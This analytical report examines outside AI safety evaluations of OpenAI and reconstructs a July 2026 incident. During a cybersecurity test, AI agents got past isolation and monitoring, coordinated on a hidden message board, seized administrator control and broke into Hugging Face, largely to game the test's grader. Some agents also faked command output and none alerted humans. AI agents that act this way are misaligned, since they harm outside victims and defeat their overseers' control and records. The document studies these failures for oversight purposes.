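In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the new evaluators have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. In the same article, OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

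Von Arx is right that this is well short of what an employee can see. An employee can notice a problem in a channel they happen to be reading, whereas an evaluator with an agreed list of materials mostly finds problems where somebody expected them. OpenAI's reluctance is not surprising, because access to all of Slack would expose private conversations and trade secrets. But OpenAI could still let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss safety incidents.

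Mowshowitz points out a larger omission, which is that none of the four tasks involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could answer all the agreed questions well without discovering that the company had dropped a test shortly before a launch. These agreements will therefore provide evidence about the gap between documented process and actual practice only where a task happens to involve it.

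### When staff say something the company won't confirm

Apollo's agreement includes an unusual rule that it cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in May because it was slowing down training. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish it. But the only evidence of the reason might be the engineer's memory of a meeting. Unless Apollo found a record, it could publish the reason only if OpenAI confirmed switching off a safeguard to save time. Otherwise, Apollo might report only that the monitor was off, and readers wouldn't know whether this was a technical fault or a choice.

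Apollo's rule has advantages, because employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes have grudges, and a published claim about a company should have more support than a single conversation. But a researcher who interviews people can normally publish an unconfirmed account, as long as readers know that it comes from one person. Ren's red teamer said his boss hinted that he should let the blue team win, and that story could not have been published under Apollo's rule unless the company had agreed to it or left a record.

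As a result, the published findings will probably cover systems, which leave logs, more than pressure, doubt or disagreement, which often leave no record. The loss is serious because interviews are often the only way to learn about these things. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces the loss but can't remove it, since a refusal could mean that OpenAI has something to hide, that it thinks the employee is mistaken or that its lawyers attest to very little.

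The choice of interviewees adds another bias. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to speak privately would have to let their employer know first. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let an evaluator hear from people the company had not chosen, even if confidentiality rules still limited what the evaluator could publish.

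### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also have to believe they can speak safely. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had found more in an internal investigation than the researchers described in their public letter. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

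The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.

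The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked to see their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and METR has since hired him.

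Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, and when she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Most companies would have dismissed the researchers if they did share secrets, but OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Disappearing messages also make it harder for either side to prove what was said.

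Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could change what employees tell evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Balesni says some worry about searches of their personal phones. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. Still, even employees who don't believe the researchers' whole account could become more careful if they are unsure which conversations are allowed.

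A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is:

1 − (1 − 0.30)^10 = 0.97

If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. If also only three of the ten are on the company's list of approved staff, it falls further, to 14%. In both cases the evaluator would hear fewer complaints and might take this as a sign that the company had fewer problems.

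Without reopening the dismissals, OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and through which channels. Anthropic has done part of this by instructing its staff to share information with METR unless it belongs to an excluded category such as model architecture. Employees can rely on an instruction to share much more easily than on permission they have to interpret alone.

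### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI in December

In early December, less than three weeks after the agreements, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of withholding the access it had promised. Meinke wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of a model's training, reinforcement learning, as the entire scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports both accounts.

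Access to the training run is valuable. Apollo Research has itself argued that outsiders should examine a model's training, because tests of the finished model will not be enough to reveal scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. But Apollo agreed to assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work against its developers:

- training did not reward it;
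- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records of one training run mainly concern the first claim. They can't show what models did later, when staff used them for ordinary work.

The third claim is difficult even with good access, because it says that something never happened. If an evaluator reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempt, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about:

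upper limit = 3 / n

Even with no subversion attempts found in 30,000 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. If staff had produced 10 million transcripts, there could be up to 1,000 attempts among them. An automated search could cover all 10 million, but the result would depend on whether the search can detect subversion, which is close to the fourth claim.

Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if it listed what Apollo asked for, what it received and which claims it could not assess as a result. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke a promise or the two disagreed about what "initial access" meant.

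## Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Embedded evaluators look for problems a company may have, while incident investigators start with a problem it certainly had and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Two long accounts came out on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was written by three outsiders and describes what the agents did and why. Both reports cover the agents in much more detail than the staff responsible for them.

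### From the first warnings to the discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for this test to measure a model's full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

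| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they let continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service; staff find that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuild it |
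| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source |

OpenAI discovered partly by luck that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged agents inside OpenAI's own network. Responders then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face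 had noticed the attack and shut the agents out a week before OpenAI knew they were responsible.

### Six days with the records

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

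The best part of their method was checking whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so a report based on them could have missed most of the attack.

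For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found a definite or likely author for 99. They conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. This sample alone does not quite support that, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

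The check covers only the main message board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and the text search would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. The investigators looked for other channels and think these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

### How the investigators counted 1,200 and 700 agents

Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 figure appears to come from the text search, which is easy to repeat and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The count may include a few agents that read the board and did little else.

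The second number is softer. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as searching for exposed passwords. So an agent could count as a participant without ever touching Hugging Face's systems. The report gives no error rates for this step, and they could matter a lot:

agents flagged = true participants × detection rate + other agents × false alarm rate

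A count of 700 out of 1,200 agents would mean about 610 true participants if the method detected 95% of participants and wrongly flagged 20% of the other agents. It would mean about 870 if the method detected 80% of participants and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. These error rates are invented, but the investigators could have estimated the real ones by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts themselves.

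Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents that found the board (58%) joined the attack, but that percentage understates how readily agents joined. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours and were active when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Many of the others had probably finished before the attack began. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never found the board.

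The investigators relied on AI because nobody could have read the transcripts in the time available. At about 0.75 words per token, a million-token transcript takes roughly 50 hours to read, and many were several times longer. Reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying to them, but admit that they might have missed one. Having a different company's model repeat the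 main counts would have been a useful check.

### What the agents wanted

To infer motive, the investigators used the agents' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tagged each one's reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or getting access to it | 97 |
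| Finding solutions or other agents' past attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons for the attack. When the model had to choose a main one, it picked the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The investigators therefore think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how to fool the scoring program. OpenAI's report instead describes agents trying to find or steal answers, and KQED gives the same explanation.

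The tags don't settle the disagreement. Both motives were very common, the investigators did not check the tags carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that started the attack the day before. A model's written reasoning also only partly shows why it acts. Here it is decent evidence that the agents were trying to pass the test, which both reports accept, but weaker evidence of exactly how they hoped Hugging Face would help.

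The investigators have stronger evidence for rejecting an earlier claim, reported by Fortune (2026), that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Fortune's report appeared in late July, after Hugging Face published its own findings. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not what they had written beforehand. In several transcripts, agents state plainly that the attack was outside the task. One agent concluded "We should continue" after noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack.

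OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks were part of the cause. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent stuck on one has the same reason to look for another way.

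### What the outsiders were not allowed to study

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all concerned the agents. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for improvement. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

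METR had called for broader inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. METR conceded that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. That is a good reason to start with the narrower inquiry, but no outside team has published the broader one.

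OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from omissions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admit that they worried, while drafting, about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Air crash investigators are indeed more independent, since they don't need the airline's permission to publish. But the comparison is less fair on speed, because the public had a detailed account of this incident within six weeks.

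The narrow scope is unfortunate for a study of safety work, because outsiders examined the agents' decisions in detail but almost everything known about the decisions of OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI.

### Intended safeguards and actual events

OpenAI's report describes how its test environment was supposed to work, but OpenAI wrote that description after the incident. A dated policy or design document from before July would be better evidence of the documented process, because nobody could have written it with the outcome in mind. With that weakness, the comparison looks like this:

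| Subject | What OpenAI says it intended | What the reports describe | Status of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None, or limited access through central controls | Agents reached the open internet and Hugging Face | Established; both reports agree |
| Separation of agents | A separate environment for each run | Agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files | Established; the number of attackers is inferred |
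| Monitoring | Enough visibility to trace a model's network activity | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week after it ended | Delay established; its causes partly inferred |
| Response to the June alert | An AI safety incident plan existed | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Decision established by OpenAI's admission; reasons unknown |
| Restart on 7 July | Fixes in place before tests resumed | Agents reached the internet again the next day | Sequence established; who judged the fixes sufficient is unknown |
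| Reliable records | Logs that agents could not alter | The reports appear to disagree | Unknown |

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had faked the output of a command. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different set of records from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report says whether they do. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, so they probably didn't distort the reconstruction much, but a more careful fake would have been harder to find.

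The cause of the monitoring delay is clearer. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it says it had mostly used them on internal coding agents and much less on research runs like these. This probably helped the agents go unnoticed, but it doesn't fully explain the delay, because people at OpenAI had noticed the message board twice by the end of June.

The security tool raised an alert in June, and responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and probing the network. They let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board, or of its significance, in early July. The information apparently stopped somewhere between the on-call staff and those leaders, but the report doesn't describe what the on-call staff wrote down, whom they told or which rule they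 were following.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan and clarifying who may pause or end a run. This suggests that the old plan was vague on both points. If so, the fault may have been in the documented process rather than in how staff followed it.

### What a court could bring out

Several American states have asked for more evidence. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand from 15 states and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". Three weeks later Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These are allegations by elected officials, and "complete lack" is an exaggeration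 on the evidence so far, because OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July. A better criticism is that the company did too little after the first alarm and restarted the tests too soon after the second.

California opened its own investigation by early September and sued OpenAI in November. Its claims are also allegations until a court tests them. In the August report, OpenAI defended its conduct by saying that the models' actions were unintended, that the main model was never meant for release, and that the incident did not affect customer data. The company also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

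Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, says that Bonta helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments. One was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Neither August report says whether that committee reviewed a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

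In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Several records would help to fill the gaps in the table:

- the incident plan and the design of the test environment as they stood before July;
- the on-call staff's notes and messages from 27 June;
- whatever approval led to the restart on 7 July, and any objections to it;
- a full list of earlier alerts, including the harmless ones.

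Court evidence has its own biases. Lawyers look for documents that help their side, and witnesses who could be blamed have reason to claim they remember little. A settlement could keep most of the material private. OpenAI says its lawyers hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help them, so the company may argue that some of the experts' work is confidential legal advice. An interviewer might get a franker answer from the engineer who was on call, but could not make OpenAI hand over the notes.

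### Warnings look clearer afterwards

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. This is accurate, but such signs are harder to recognise at the time than they seem afterwards. The person on call in June saw one alert among an unknown number of others, without the knowledge of the breach that lets readers connect the events from May to July.

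The number of similar alerts staff had dealt with that year matters, but neither report gives it. If there had been 200 and 199 had been false alarms, letting the run continue would have been an understandable habit, though perhaps still a bad one. If there had been only three, it would look careless.

Hindsight is a much weaker excuse for the restart. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. Even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, staff could have asked whether agents that had got past one set of controls would get past the next. They took the danger seriously enough to rebuild the service and block the known weaknesses. But the same kind of test was running again within two days, and OpenAI hadn't changed what made agents look for new weaknesses.

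Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what this attack looked like. A fairer test would use attacks the system's designers had not seen.

Even an early alert helps only if somebody acts on it:

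chance of stopping an attack = chance of an alert × chance that staff stop the run after an alert

If the new monitor caught 95% of such attacks but staff stopped only half of the runs it flagged, OpenAI would stop about 48% of the attacks. The new rule for responders is therefore at least as important as the monitor. Under this rule, responders should pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was real, so under this rule they should have paused the run.

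### Anthropic searches its old test runs

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced its agents' role, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched the records of its past evaluation runs for similar events and found three breaches of outside organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests had been wrongly configured and dated back to April. Some of the breaches may therefore have gone unrecognised for months.

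OpenAI and the outsiders investigated how one known disaster happened, while Anthropic searched its records to see whether there had been any. Studying a single disaster has the usual limits of a case study, and it also leaves out the cases in which nothing went wrong. It therefore can't show how often agents with impossible tasks simply give up, or how often staff ignore an alert and nothing happens. Finding that 90% of breaches follow an ignored alert would not show that ignoring alerts makes breaches more likely, because 90% of uneventful weeks might also include an ignored alert.

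A search of all the records can include the uneventful runs, so it can produce a rate. It still depends on how well the search works:

estimated breaches = breaches found / share of breaches the search detects

If a search detects 60% of breaches and finds three, there were probably about five in total. Anthropic could measure the detection rate by planting some breaches and counting how many the search finds. To learn why staff didn't notice a real breach at the time, somebody would still have to interview the people who set up and watched the test.

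The two methods work well in sequence. A company could search all its runs first, then pick several cases for close study, including a few in which the agents tried something forbidden and failed. OpenAI did some of this searching, using AI to review millions of past runs once it knew what to look for. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the main model.

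### Learning from near misses

Near misses, in which something goes wrong but causes little or no harm, are especially useful because they are more common than serious incidents. A lab that has one serious breach a year would need many years to learn whether a new safeguard helps. If it also records 40 near misses a year, it might see a difference within months. Near misses are also easier to discuss honestly, since there is no victim and probably no lawsuit.

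OpenAI had at least three warnings by 5 July: the forbidden internet access in May, the alert in June and the loss of administrator control that it found that day. Its staff fixed specific faults after the last of these, but the reports contain no sign that anyone asked what the three had in common. Agents kept finding ways to communicate and get online when they could not do a task as intended.

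The transcripts also contain near misses in which an agent held back. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher who controlled a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Investigators could compare such cases with otherwise similar ones to learn what makes an agent stop. There is little reason to expect agents to raise the alarm, though, since a search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

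One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The breach at Hugging Face became public because it harmed an outside company, which disclosed it. The warnings of May and June harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and the public learned of them only because the breach followed. Other labs may have had similar near misses that were never followed by a breach, and they have no obvious reason to publish them. A confidential system for sharing such reports between companies would help, provided staff can report mistakes without fearing for their jobs.
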